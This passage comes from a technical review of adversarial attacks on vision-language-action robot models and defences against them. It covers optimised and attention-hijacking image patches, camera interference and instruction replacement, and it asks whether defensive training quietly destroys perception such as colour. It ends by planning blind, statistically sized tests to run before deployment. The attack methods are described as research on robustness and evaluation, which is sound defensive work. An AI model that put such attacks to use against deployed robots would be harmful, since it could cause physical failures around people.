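| Spatial | 14.1 | 17.9 | 100 | 39.4 |
| Object | 12.0 | 17.3 | 100 | 58.6 |
| Goal | 26.9 | 22.8 | 100 | 73.9 |
| Long | 48.1 | 49.0 | 100 | 91.2 |

Xu and colleagues report an average rise in clean failure of 1.6 points (averaging the four suites' results gives 1.5). That average combines rises of 5.3 points on Object and 3.8 on Spatial with a fall of 4.1 on Goal. On Object, the defended model failed 44% more often than the undefended one. Each figure covers 1,500 trials, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise on Object, although a second round of fine-tuning might give a different result.

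The improvement on Goal may come from an unusually poor baseline. The undefended OpenVLA failed 26.9% of Goal trials in these tests, but only 20.8% in the published scores that *PLaW-VLA* compiled. Compared with those published scores, the defended model does worse on all four suites, by about 3 points on average. Comparisons between laboratories are rough, and the team's own baseline is fairer in principle, but the low average depends heavily on Goal.

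### What the encoder learns about hidden objects

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a patch may sometimes cover an important object, because the recorded images don't come with object positions, and that this could harm the encoder. The second term of the loss suggests how, although no experiment has checked it. If the patch hides a bowl, the target features still describe the bowl, so training rewards the encoder for reporting something it can't see. Taken alone, the second term is smallest when the encoder outputs the average of all the clean features that would fit the visible part of the image:

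$$\mathcal{E}^{*}(v\oplus\delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_{\text{orig}}(v)\,\big|\,v\oplus\delta\big]$$

In LIBERO the bowl starts in almost the same place every time, so this average is a good guess and the encoder can fill in the bowl from the rest of the layout. In a kitchen where someone has moved the bowl and left a cloth in its place, filling it in could make the robot reach for a bowl that isn't there. The first term limits the damage because it requires the original features whenever nothing is covered. Any harm should therefore appear mostly when something hides the object, and an overall success rate doesn't report those cases separately.

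The team noticed that the optimised patches resembled a robot arm, and suspects that the encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance. The version of OpenVLA they tested has only a single camera and no other sensor input, so it has to find its own gripper in the image. A further risk is therefore that an encoder that learns to disregard arm-like patterns might locate the real gripper less precisely. That would cause missed grasps and could explain some of the extra failures on Object and Spatial, but the team doesn't report how the failed trials went wrong.

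### Camera interference

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated six kinds of interference with a robot's cameras, including laser glare, coloured stripes and blur. Their defence trains a model on clean data, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data is altered. The kind and strength of the interference are random, so this is data augmentation, although they call it adversarial training.

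They put the loss in clean success at approximately 3%, but their own results give a smaller figure. The table shows the change in percentage points for four models. π0-FAST is a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | −2.9 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.1 | −2.85 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +0.2 | −0.4 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
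| π0 | +0.6 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −7.8 | −2.35 |
| π0-FAST | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

The average loss across all 16 combinations is 1.4 points, and OpenVLA is the only model that loses about 3. But π0's success rate on Long fell from 85.2% to 77.4%, so it failed about 1.5 times as often. This drop accounts for a third of the net loss in the table.

The size of that drop is uncertain. The undefended scores for OpenVLA and π0 match the published ones to the decimal, which suggests that Lu and colleagues took them from earlier papers rather than measuring them on their own models. The defended π0 also scored 82.6% on Long under moderate blur, five points more than on clean images. The defence may well have made long tasks harder for π0, but we can't tell from these figures how much harder, or which part of the tasks was affected.

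The protection was uneven. Under moderate blur, OpenVLA's success on Object rose from 0% to 66.6%. When the interference cut the picture and rejoined it incorrectly, success rose only from 0.6% to 3.4%.

### Completing tasks without an instruction

Lu and colleagues also simulated attacks on the microphone that receives the robot's instructions. In one, the word "None" replaces the instruction. They ran this test on undefended models, but it matters for every defence judged by LIBERO scores. OpenVLA-OFT had the following success rates, in per cent.

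| Suite | Normal instruction | No instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 61.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 10.2 |
| Long | 94.5 | 80.8 |

Each scene in the Object suite has only one instruction, so the model can tell the task from the picture. A defence could therefore destroy the link between the word "ketchup" and the ketchup bottle, and OpenVLA-OFT might still score about 98% on this suite, which is meant to test object recognition.

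The other three models did much worse on Object without an instruction, with success rates ranging from 47.0% for π0-FAST to 0% for OpenVLA. They may have failed only because "None" is unlike any instruction in their training data, so this doesn't prove that they normally use the words to find the object.

The Goal suite is a better test because its ten tasks share one scene. A robot that always carried out the same task would succeed about 10% of the time, almost exactly what OpenVLA-OFT scored. With normal instructions, all four defended models scored at least 76.8% on Goal, so they could still tell the ten instructions apart. However, they could do this by recognising whole sentences, without connecting each word to something in the picture.

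Some models also need little visual detail to succeed on LIBERO. Under the strongest simulated blur, the undefended π0-FAST still completed 96% of Object tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 and π0-FAST may have memorised which movements go with which scenes and instructions. On a real arm, π0-FAST failed all ten attempts under the same kind of attack. A defence that made a model insensitive to fine detail might therefore barely reduce its success rate in simulation but greatly reduce it on a real robot.

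### Protecting attention

Yin and Zhang (2026) argue in *VLAGuard* that matching features across the whole image doesn't protect what a robot arm needs most, the exact position of the object. They say a patch usually makes an arm fail because the model loses this position, even if it still identifies the object correctly. The model's attention shares across the image tokens add up to 1, so a patch that draws a large share leaves less for the gripper and the target.

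They optimised patches to attract attention in this way. The patches caused the undefended OpenVLA to fail every LIBERO trial, and OpenVLA with Xu and colleagues' defence to fail 96.6% of trials.

Their own defence, attention-protective fine-tuning, uses two copies of the model. The teacher is frozen and sees clean images, while the student sees the same images with a patch. Training changes only the student's visual encoder, and minimises

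$$\mathcal{L}=0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}+1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}+0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}}$$

- The feature term makes the student's features point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- The attention term penalises differences between the two models in how they divide their attention when they produce a movement.
- The geometry term preserves the similarities between pairs of image regions, with more weight on regions that matter to the instruction.
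- The time term makes the student's attention move from one frame to the next as the teacher's does.

Yin and Zhang then removed terms to see what each contributed. The table gives average percentage failure rates over the four suites. For the full defence, they optimised the patches again with access to the defended encoder, which makes the test stricter.

| Training | Clean | Patched |
|---|---|---|
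| none | 23.2 | 100 |
| all four terms | 23.3 | 25.9 |
| without the attention term | 23.8 | 87.5 |
| without the feature term | 31.6 | 44.4 |
| attention term only | 33.5 | 54.4 |

The attention term provides most of the protection, but with that term alone the model failed 33.5% of clean trials, ten percentage points more than without any defence. The feature term preserves clean performance. So a model can learn to attend to the right places and still lose information about what is there. An attention map centred on the correct ball therefore would not prove that the model can detect the ball's colour.

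With the full defence, clean failure was exactly 0.1 points higher than without it on each of the four suites. The standard errors of these figures range from 0.4 to 2.0 points, so such small, uniform differences would be unusual even if the defence had no effect.

The comparison with Xu and colleagues' defence contains errors too. Of the 20 failure rates that both papers list for that defence, 7 differ. Xu and colleagues give 58.6% for their own attack on Object, for instance, while Yin and Zhang give 99.8%. Three of the wrong figures appear one row further down in Xu and colleagues' table, so they were probably copied into the wrong rows. The errors don't consistently favour the new defence, and on two of the three older attacks they make the earlier defence look better than it was. Still, the original paper is the better source for the earlier defence's results. Only Yin and Zhang report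 the 96.6% figure, so it can't be checked against a second source.

They also ran 2,000 trials on a real arm, 100 for each of five tasks under four conditions. Average success was 71.6% for the undefended model without a patch and 23.0% with one. With a patch, it was 40.6% for Xu and colleagues' defence and 67.4% for the new one. The team never ran a defended model without a patch, so the trials don't directly measure how much either defence lowers success when no patch is present. If the model with the new defence would do at least as well without a patch as with one, that reduction is at most about 4 points on average over these tasks.

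One of the five tasks was to sort a cube into the correct region. The defended model succeeded in 66% of these trials with a patch, compared with 70% for the undefended model without one. If the cube's colour determined the region, this result would be some evidence that the model could still use colour, but Yin and Zhang say only that the cube had to go in the correct target region. They acknowledge that tying the encoder to its original features might affect how the model handles unfamiliar surroundings and unusual shapes, and leave that to future research.

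### Training on many kinds of disturbance

Two further methods cover a much wider range of changes. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested one of them, RobustVLA, on 17 kinds of disturbance to images, instructions, movements and surroundings. During training, RobustVLA repeatedly selects the kind of input change that currently raises the loss most. It also searches for the worst small changes to the pixels and recorded movements, so it is closer to true adversarial training than random augmentation is.

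π0's average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6% to 76.6%, while its success on clean inputs fell only from 96.0% to 95.5%. A control model trained on randomly chosen input changes averaged about 62% under the disturbances, no better than the undefended model. For OpenVLA, Guo and colleagues report success under the disturbances but not on clean inputs.

RobustVLA requires the same movement after every input change, on the grounds that the task stays the same. This is fairly safe for colour, because the method's colour jitter varies saturation and brightness but, like ChromaGuard, leaves hue unchanged.

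Perception of position may be at more risk, because one of the disturbances shifts the whole picture by up to 15% of its width or height. A shifted picture of a bowl can look like an ordinary picture of a bowl in a different place, yet the target movement stays the same. The model could still work out the bowl's position by comparing it with the arm or the table. If it learned instead to rely on where bowls usually stand, LIBERO results would not readily show this. Guo and colleagues did not test the model with objects moved to new positions.

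Every model tested on a real arm succeeded in all clean trials after 25 demonstrations per task. Two of the four tasks name a colour, such as picking up the blue bowl on the blue plate, but no test made the arm choose between objects that differed only in colour.

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) are concerned that training on disturbed inputs makes a model less sensitive to fine detail that it needs on clean ones, so *STRONG-VLA* trains the model in two stages. The model first trains for 50,000 steps on increasingly severe disturbances, then for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate.

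After the first stage alone, OpenVLA averaged 45.0% success under the visual disturbances it had trained on, compared with 47.0% for the undefended model. Adding the second stage raised the average to 51.3%. With both stages, clean success fell by 1.00 point for OpenVLA and 0.75 points for OpenVLA-OFT, and rose by 2.75 points for π0.

Finishing training on clean data takes little compute and could also help other defences. But it can restore only what the clean demonstrations require, so it may not bring back the use of colour where colour is a redundant cue. The team's only real-robot task was putting a cube on a plate, which doesn't require choosing between objects.

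### Features that the tests did not isolate

The table brings together average clean success on LIBERO before and after each defence, in per cent.

| Defence | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 74.7 → 73.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Lu and colleagues | 76.5 → 73.7 | 97.1 → 96.4 | 94.2 → 91.8 |
| Yin and Zhang | 76.8 → 76.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | not reported | not tested | 96.0 → 95.5 |
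| Xie and colleagues | 70.3 → 69.3 | 96.5 → 95.8 | 89.8 → 92.5 |

None of these defences lowered the average clean score by more than 3 points. But undefended scores for OpenVLA differ by more than 6 points between papers, as do those for π0. Differences in training and testing therefore change clean scores more than the defences do, and a loss confined to one or two tasks could easily go unnoticed.

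Smaller evaluations are even less likely to detect a loss of perception. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a defence that detects an attack and then intervenes. OpenVLA's clean success averaged 68% both with and without the defence, over 100 trials per suite. With so few trials, a true difference of 10 points on a single suite could be mistaken for random variation. Still, this kind of defence should be less likely to harm perception if it leaves the model's weights unchanged and its detector rarely reacts to clean images.

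Several abilities remain untested in all the models that received defensive training:

- **Choosing by colour alone.** Coloured stripes and changes in saturation make colour less reliable during training, and no test used objects that differed in nothing else.
- **Finding an object in an unusual place.** Shifted and rotated pictures could weaken this ability, and LIBERO hardly varies the starting positions.
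- **Noticing that a hidden object has gone.** Patches and masks can cover the target while the training target stays the same, and no test removed an object from its usual place.
- **Reading labels or telling similar packages apart.** Blur and noise remove this detail, and at least one model can complete the Object suite without knowing which object it should fetch.

The Goal results make a complete loss of instruction-following unlikely. For the four listed abilities, the published scores are consistent with both no loss and a loss as severe as SmolVLA's.

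## Published tests of what a robot model uses

Researchers use input interventions to find out whether a robot model uses part of its input. They remove, swap or alter an image, an instruction or a sensor reading, then check whether the robot behaves differently. Several teams published such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly to explain why models with very high LIBERO scores did badly elsewhere. These tests could also help show whether a defence has destroyed part of a model's perception, but their results are easy to misread.

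### What a high LIBERO score leaves open

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) repeats LIBERO's tasks with small changes. Models that scored 90% or more on the original tasks fell to nearly zero, and the paper attributes their high scores largely to memorisation of the training set.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) explains that the benchmark changes the object, its position, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. If an object only looks different or the instruction is reworded, the robot should move as before. Only changes of position and task require a new movement, so only they test whether the model detects the change. A model that had lost its colour perception might handle altered objects better than before.

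Newer models do much better. *Beyond Which* (2026) presents one that scores 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO, though this is still almost 37 points below its 98.9% on LIBERO.

Other teams removed or replaced the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three models on LIBERO with no instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used a generic command such as "do something", and *DERAIL* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change midway through a task, used "remain still". The last row of the table is from *LangForce* (2026), which trained a model without instructions. All figures are success rates in per cent.

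| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | "remain still" | 58.4 | 96.2 | 9.2 | 77.4 |
| π0 | none | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 |
| π0 | generic command | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0 | "remain still" | 26.2 | 30.2 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| π0.5 | none | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 |
| π0.5 | generic command | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
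| π0.5 | "remain still" | 67.4 | 66.6 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| trained without instructions | none | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 |

The last row shows that on three of the benchmark's four suites, a model can learn to succeed in at least 86% of trials without ever receiving an instruction, because the scene reveals the task. Lu and colleagues' earlier test without instructions, in *Phantom Menace*, suggested the same.

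The other rows show how trained models perform when the instruction is removed, which is a separate question. Fang and colleagues describe all three models as retaining high performance, but π0 averaged only 18.5%. Scores also depend on what replaces the instruction, since π0.5 scored about 20 points lower on Spatial with a generic command than with none. As in Lu and colleagues' test, models may score low because the input is unfamiliar rather than because they depend on the words.

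Fang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by requesting other feasible tasks in the same scenes. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. A merely confused robot would rarely complete the original task, so the scene must have been driving these movements. When the team removed the object of the original task from one group of scenes, average success with the same instructions rose from 20% to 40%.

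The opposite bias may exist as well. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) attributes failures to instruction shortcuts that override what the model sees.

### Inconsistent answers and mirrored roads

In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (2026), de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues built a more systematic set of tests. They used general vision-language models instead of VLA models, and had them steer a simulated car from pictures of the road taken from above. The possible answers were left, right, straight, slow and stop. For each of 144 pictures, every model received the same prompt with eight versions of the image:

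- the real picture
- the same picture a second time
- a plain grey rectangle
- random coloured pixels
- another picture from the same traffic scenario
- a picture from a different scenario
- no image
- the real picture mirrored across the direction of the road

The simplest measure of dependence on the image is the share of pictures for which the grey rectangle changes the answer. For the model Kimi-K3 this was 0.771, which looks like strong dependence. But Kimi-K3 gave a different answer to the identical picture 79.2% of the time. The team therefore subtracts this self-disagreement:

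$$\underbrace{0.771}_{\text{grey changes the answer}}-\underbrace{0.792}_{\text{repetition changes the answer}}=-0.021$$

By this measure, the grey image made no more difference than asking the model again. Tests on robot arms need the same check, because models such as π0 and SmolVLA generate each movement from random noise.

The subtraction can also hide real dependence on the image. Suppose a model answers real pictures at random, with "slow" 60% of the time and "stop" 40%, and always answers "slow" to a grey one. Two of its answers to the same real picture differ 48% of the time, but its answer to a real picture differs from its grey-image answer only 40% of the time. Its corrected score is therefore −0.08, although the image clearly matters. In a separate statistical test, Kimi-K3's mix of answers varied with the type of image, so the image probably had some influence, but individual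 answers were too erratic to guide a robot.

A blank image is a poor test on its own, as the results for MiniCPM-V-4.5 show. The model was perfectly consistent, and replacing the picture with a grey rectangle changed every answer, giving the highest possible dependence score of 1. Yet it answered "slow" to 142 of the 144 real pictures and "stop" to everything that wasn't a road. Replacing a picture with one from a different scenario left 98.6% of its answers unchanged. The model detected that the blank input was abnormal but made almost no use of what a normal picture showed.

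The mirrored pictures test whether a model uses the side on which something lies. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had passed the other tests, and its answers varied with the distance to the car ahead: it typically stopped at 5 metres, slowed at 27 and moved left at 33. When a picture is mirrored, "left" should become "right". That never happened in the 50 cases where it could have, and the model didn't answer "right" to any image in the experiment. A simple program that measured positions from the pixels passed the mirror test, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

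No one could have learned any of this from the driving score, because a controller that always slowed down crashed in 3.1% of simulated runs, while a scripted controller that knew the true position of every car crashed in 37.5%.

### Hiding the object, the gripper or the background

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested VLA models by covering one region of the camera images at a time with the surrounding colour, black or a coarse mosaic. The table shows the drop in average success rate over the four LIBERO suites for each change, in percentage points.

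| Hidden region | Fill | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target object | surrounding colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| target object | black | 46 | 16 | 47 |
| target object | mosaic | 29 | 14 | 18 |
| gripper | surrounding colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| gripper | black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| whole robot | surrounding colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| whole robot | black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| background | black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
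| background | mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

A black patch hides an object's colour and texture but still marks its location, whereas filling the object with the surrounding colour hides most signs of its appearance and location. Comparing the two helps to separate how much the model relies on each. π0.5 lost 53 points when the gripper blended into its surroundings but only 7 when it was blacked out, so the model apparently relies on visual cues to the gripper's location and very little on its appearance.

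The result for the target object is harder to interpret. On the Object suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 61.6% of trials with the target blacked out, down from 95.6%. It may not have needed the object's appearance, but nothing else in the picture was black, so the patch also marked the target's location.

Another model, X-VLA, gave the clearest negative result. It succeeded in 94.2% of Object trials when the target was filled in with the surrounding colour, compared with 98.6% normally. Evidently, it could go to a remembered location or infer the location from the rest of the image. On Long, the same change cut its success rate from 96.0% to 46.4%, so conclusions about how much a model needs to see its target can depend on the suite.

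Large drops in performance are weaker evidence, because none of these models had trained on images with holes in them. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the drops, because some equally artificial patches did almost no harm.

Shi and colleagues also recorded where each model directed its attention. On Long, OpenVLA's most heavily weighted image region lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time, compared with 63% for π0.5. However, when the team blocked attention from the movement outputs to the image, average success fell further for π0.5 (from 96.9% to 1.0%) than for OpenVLA (from 70.5% to 23.4%). Attention maps, which show where a model takes information from, don't measure how much that information affects the movement.

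Blocking a connection is a better test of cause, but it can also mislead. π0.5 lost only 1.3 points when its movement outputs could no longer draw on the instruction words, but by that stage the words had already changed the image features. When the team instead stopped the words and image from influencing each other earlier in the computation, success on Goal fell from 96.0% to 11.5%. If blocking a connection does little harm, that therefore shows only that the model doesn't need that connection. Shi and colleagues add that the failures caused by blocking may differ from those in an unfamiliar room.

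### Images that contradict the instruction

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested which input determines a model's movement when its inputs conflict. They trained a small VLA model on short movements in a single direction, such as "move upward to approach the target". During the test they kept the instruction and the arm's reported position fixed and changed only the image, with 100 cases for each condition. They scored each movement by its similarity to the demonstrated direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning a right angle to it.

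| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| matching | 98% | 0.95 |
| removed | 63% | 0.16 |
| unrelated, from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| from the opposite movement | 35% | 0.03 |

Without an image, the model did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Unfamiliarity could explain this, as with other missing inputs. The contradictory image is more informative because it resembles the model's training images, and a model that uses it should make a specific error. A rate of 35% in 100 cases is clearly below chance, so the image often shifted the movement in the wrong direction. It didn't fully determine the movement, or the similarity would have been close to −1. The image also disagreed with the arm's reported position, which may have added some confusion.

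Lin and colleagues treat dependence on the image as a fault because they want models to follow instructions more closely. In a defended model, less dependence on the image could also be a fault. If the model's arm kept moving as instructed despite a contradictory image, the defence might have improved its use of language, or the model might have stopped using the camera.

### Replacing one input at a time

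*DERAIL* reports the largest comparison of whole inputs, with 2,000 LIBERO trials per model and condition. The researchers replaced every camera image with a uniform greyish one, replaced every instruction with "remain still", or froze the arm's reported state at its starting value. Two of the five models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which build on predictions of how a scene will change. The scores for unaltered inputs come from earlier publications.

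| Model | Normal | Uniform image | "Remain still" | Frozen arm state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 41.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 7.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 55.6 | not an input |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 86.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 0.1 | 58.7 | not an input |

Without a usable image, all five models failed almost completely. The few successes were accidents. π0 and π0.5 kept drifting and turning in the same direction, and sometimes hit the stove's knob, which completed the task of turning on the stove. Judged by success rate alone, this would have looked like a little remaining skill.

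In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a small model without images scored between 82.2% and 96.0% on three LIBERO suites and 31.8% on Long, so the failures in *DERAIL* don't show that LIBERO requires sight. The results probably differ because this model was trained without images, while the five models in *DERAIL* lost theirs only at test time. If so, those five must have failed partly because a uniform image was so unlike their training images.

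Freezing the arm state has a similar problem, because the cameras show the arm moving while its sensor readings indicate that it is still. Fast-WAM's high score shows that it largely doesn't need updated readings. π0's low score could mean that it needs them, or that the conflict between the readings and the images caused its errors.

A smaller experiment in the same study is easier to interpret. OpenVLA-OFT started partway through reaching for a bowl, in 20 different starting arrangements, and was instructed to "remain still". With normal images, the robot lifted the bowl all 20 times. When the researchers masked everything except the robot and the bowl, so that even the plate where the bowl belonged was hidden, it still lifted the bowl 17 times. When they hid the robot in the main camera's view and froze the wrist camera's image, it never lifted the bowl. The images showing only the robot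 and the bowl were also unlike the training data, so unfamiliar images alone didn't stop the robot. The model apparently needed an up-to-date view of the gripper in relation to the bowl.

The model might never have learned what "remain still" means, so the researchers trained it on 100 examples of staying still and gave the command in the middle of other tasks. The gripper still travelled an average of 41 cm over the next 100 steps.

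The study also traced a loss of information inside π0.5 as the gripper approached a bottle. In the language backbone, the differences between four instructions stayed at about 95% of their size earlier in the movement, but in the action expert they shrank to less than a fifth. The main measurements cover a single trajectory, but they show how information can be present in the backbone while barely affecting the movement. Something similar may have happened to colour information in the defended SmolVLA.

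### Perfect training accuracy with black images

Before their robot had done anything useful, Hochedel and Lalonde found signs that their model was not using its images. Their paper, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, which shares its main title with the survey cited earlier, studies a UR5e industrial arm. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on small sets of their own recordings, and its accuracy at predicting the recorded movements quickly reached 1.0. Training looked much the same when they replaced the images with black ones.

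The black-image control is easy to run and its result is alarming, but the result may reflect a fault in the training setup rather than a tendency of the model. OpenVLA receives only an image and an instruction, so with black images its input is the same at every moment of a recording, although the recorded movements differ. No model could predict them all correctly from that input. If accuracy really did approach 1.0 on black images, something else must have gone wrong, such as a scaling error that gave nearly all movements the same code.

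Hochedel and Lalonde also added heavy random noise to the images of one recorded task, sweeping a green cloth. The cloth became very hard to make out, but the predicted path stayed close to the recorded one. Brightening the noisy images caused a larger deviation. They suspect that the model relied on general image statistics or on biases from its training, rather than on the cloth.

A paper on defences could present the same result as evidence of robustness to noise. To distinguish robustness from a lack of visual control, a test has to change something that should alter the robot's movement. Before any fine-tuning, Hochedel and Lalonde moved objects in front of the real arm, and its path didn't visibly change. That points to a lack of visual control, but the model wasn't performing the task in the first place, and they judged the paths by eye.

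### Whole inputs and single features

Removing a whole input can expose a model that ignores its camera, but it can't show which properties of the image matter. The SmolVLA model that could no longer choose balls by colour would probably have passed most tests of this kind. It still found and grasped balls, so a blank image or a hidden target would very likely have stopped it, and a researcher would have concluded that it used its cameras. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was in a similar position until the mirror test.

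A test of one feature changes only that feature, in a way that changes the correct response. Mirroring a road does this for left and right, and swapping the colours of two otherwise identical balls would do it for colour. Such a test covers less, because a model can pass it and still lack another feature that nobody thought to check. A failure also counts as a loss only if the undefended model does better on the same test, as the ball trials with π0.5 showed.

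None of the interventions in this section was tested on both a defended model and the same model without the defence. The closest are Watanabe and colleagues' greyscale and ball trials and the PerturBot grounding scores, which compare training methods but involve no attacker. Giving both models the same altered inputs would help separate the effect of the defence from the effect of unfamiliar inputs, but only if the inputs were equally unfamiliar to both. The greyscale trials did not meet this condition.

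## Planning a test for lost features before deployment

A test can reveal a lost feature only if it includes that feature, so a developer has to start with the features that the robot's own tasks depend on. Suppose an arm sorts bottles from a tray into two bins. Its instructions identify a bottle by its cap colour or by a letter printed on the cap, and a lamp on each bin lights up when the bin is full. The developer plans to train the arm's VLA model with Naive-Aug, the lighting defence that left SmolVLA unable to choose between red and blue balls.

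No published procedure covers the whole test. Blind trials in random order, sample sizes and rules for early stopping come from published work on comparing robot models. Two steps follow Watanabe and colleagues: comparing defended and undefended models on a task that depends on colour, with and without an attack, and counting how often the robot grasps an object of the wrong colour. Three steps are inferences from the failures of defended models: checking a list of features against the perturbation set, grouping trials to expose fixed preferences, and grading the hard cases.

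Checking skills one at a time also has a precedent. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) checks whether each updated model still has the skills that earlier updates added. It doesn't rely on overall task success, because a backup controller can finish a task after the new model has failed.

### Which features are at risk

The developer lists every feature that determines the correct movement in at least one task, then works out how each alteration in the perturbation set affects each feature.

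| Feature | Alteration in Naive-Aug | Effect on training images |
|---|---|---|
| red or blue cap | hue, ±180° | can turn one colour into the other, so the recorded movement becomes wrong |
| red or pink cap | hue, saturation and brightness | can do the same, or make the caps look more alike |
| letter on the cap | sharpness and contrast | can blur the letter, while the recorded movement stays right |
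| bin lamp on or off | brightness, 0.2 to 3 times | can hide whether the lamp is on |
| round or square cap | none | leaves the shape unchanged |

Alterations that turn one answer into another are the most dangerous, and the developer can remove them before training. In this example, that means leaving hue unchanged, as ChromaGuard does. Alterations that only hide a feature are probably less harmful, but their effect is harder to predict, so the developer needs to run trials on the features they hide.

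Cap shape is worth testing as a control. If the defended arm has become clumsier in general, it will do worse with shapes too, but if it has only lost colour, its shape score should stay the same. Adversarial training can also make a model rely less on features that none of the alterations change.

### Tasks that only one feature can solve

For each feature at risk, the developer needs trials in which nothing else reveals the correct action. To test colour, the developer places two bottles on the tray that are identical except for the colour of their caps. Each group has four trials, which give each instruction ("red" and "blue") once with the caps in their original arrangement and once with them swapped, while the bottles' two positions stay the same. A model that ignores colour gets half of the trials right, and the pattern of errors shows what it does instead.

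| Behaviour | Correct out of 4 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| uses the colour and the instruction | 4 | none |
| always takes the left bottle | 2 | whenever the target is on the right |
| always takes the blue cap | 2 | whenever the instruction is "red" |
| guesses | 2 on average | no pattern |

The four possible positions on the tray make six pairs, so one full round takes 24 trials and four rounds take 96. The same design works for the lamps, where the correct bin changes instead of the correct bottle. Both models must have learned from demonstrations in which the feature determined the movement. Otherwise the undefended model may also fail, as π0.5 did with the balls, and then the test can't show a loss.

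Hard cases belong in the plan because a model may still tell red from blue after losing finer distinctions. The developer could replace the blue cap with an orange one and then a pink one, and note where each model starts to choose wrongly. The most useful pairs are those the undefended model still gets right about 90% of the time. With red and pink objects, the undefended SmolVLA chose correctly only 67% of the time, which left little room to detect a further loss.

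The attacker's lamp may make two caps look the same in the camera image, in which case no model could choose correctly. A simple program that measures colour from the pixels can check for this. De Curtò and colleagues used a similar program to measure positions in their road pictures.

### Running the trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, is a good example of how to run the trials. The researchers controlled the starting conditions and ran the models in random order, without telling the operators which model was running. They usually ran 50 real trials per task, model and condition, and 200 in simulation. Random order is especially important in a lighting test, because daylight changes over the hours the trials take.

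They also made tasks hard enough to bring success rates to around 50%, where differences between models are easiest to see. That target doesn't suit a choice between two bottles, because guessing would also give 50%.

The developer runs the defended and undefended models under normal light and under attack. The search for the worst lamp should be done separately for each model, since a lamp chosen to defeat the undefended model may not be the worst for the defended one. For every trial, the operator records whether the arm took the right bottle, the wrong bottle or neither. The share of bottles taken that were the right ones measures colour choice separately from grasping.

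Picks from the same tray of 20 bottles aren't independent trials, because one badly placed bottle or a shadow can affect several of them. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence within runs. If results within a tray have a correlation of 0.1, 300 picks from 15 trays give about as much information as 103 independent trials (300/(1 + 19 × 0.1)).

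The developer should test the exact trained model that will go into the robot. Trials on that model are enough to decide whether to deploy it, but a general claim about the defence requires testing models from several training runs.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A success rate from a limited number of trials needs an interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends the Wilson interval:

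$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left[\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\,\right]$$

Here n is the number of trials, p̂ is the observed success rate, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval stays between 0 and 1, and it has a nonzero width even when every trial succeeds. This matters because the true success rate may still be below 100%. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates, with a different method, that 20 successes in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate as low as 83.2%.

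To compare two models, the developer needs an interval for the difference d = p̂₁ − p̂₂. A standard method combines the Wilson limits l and u of the two rates:

$$d-\sqrt{(\hat p_1-l_1)^2+(u_2-\hat p_2)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad d+\sqrt{(u_1-\hat p_1)^2+(\hat p_2-l_2)^2}$$

SmolVLA's clean success rate in the two-ball task fell from 78.8% to 48.8% with Naive-Aug, with 80 trials per condition. The estimated fall is 30 points, with an interval of about 15 to 43 points.

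The number of trials depends on the smallest fall that the developer wants to detect. For independent trials, a common formula is

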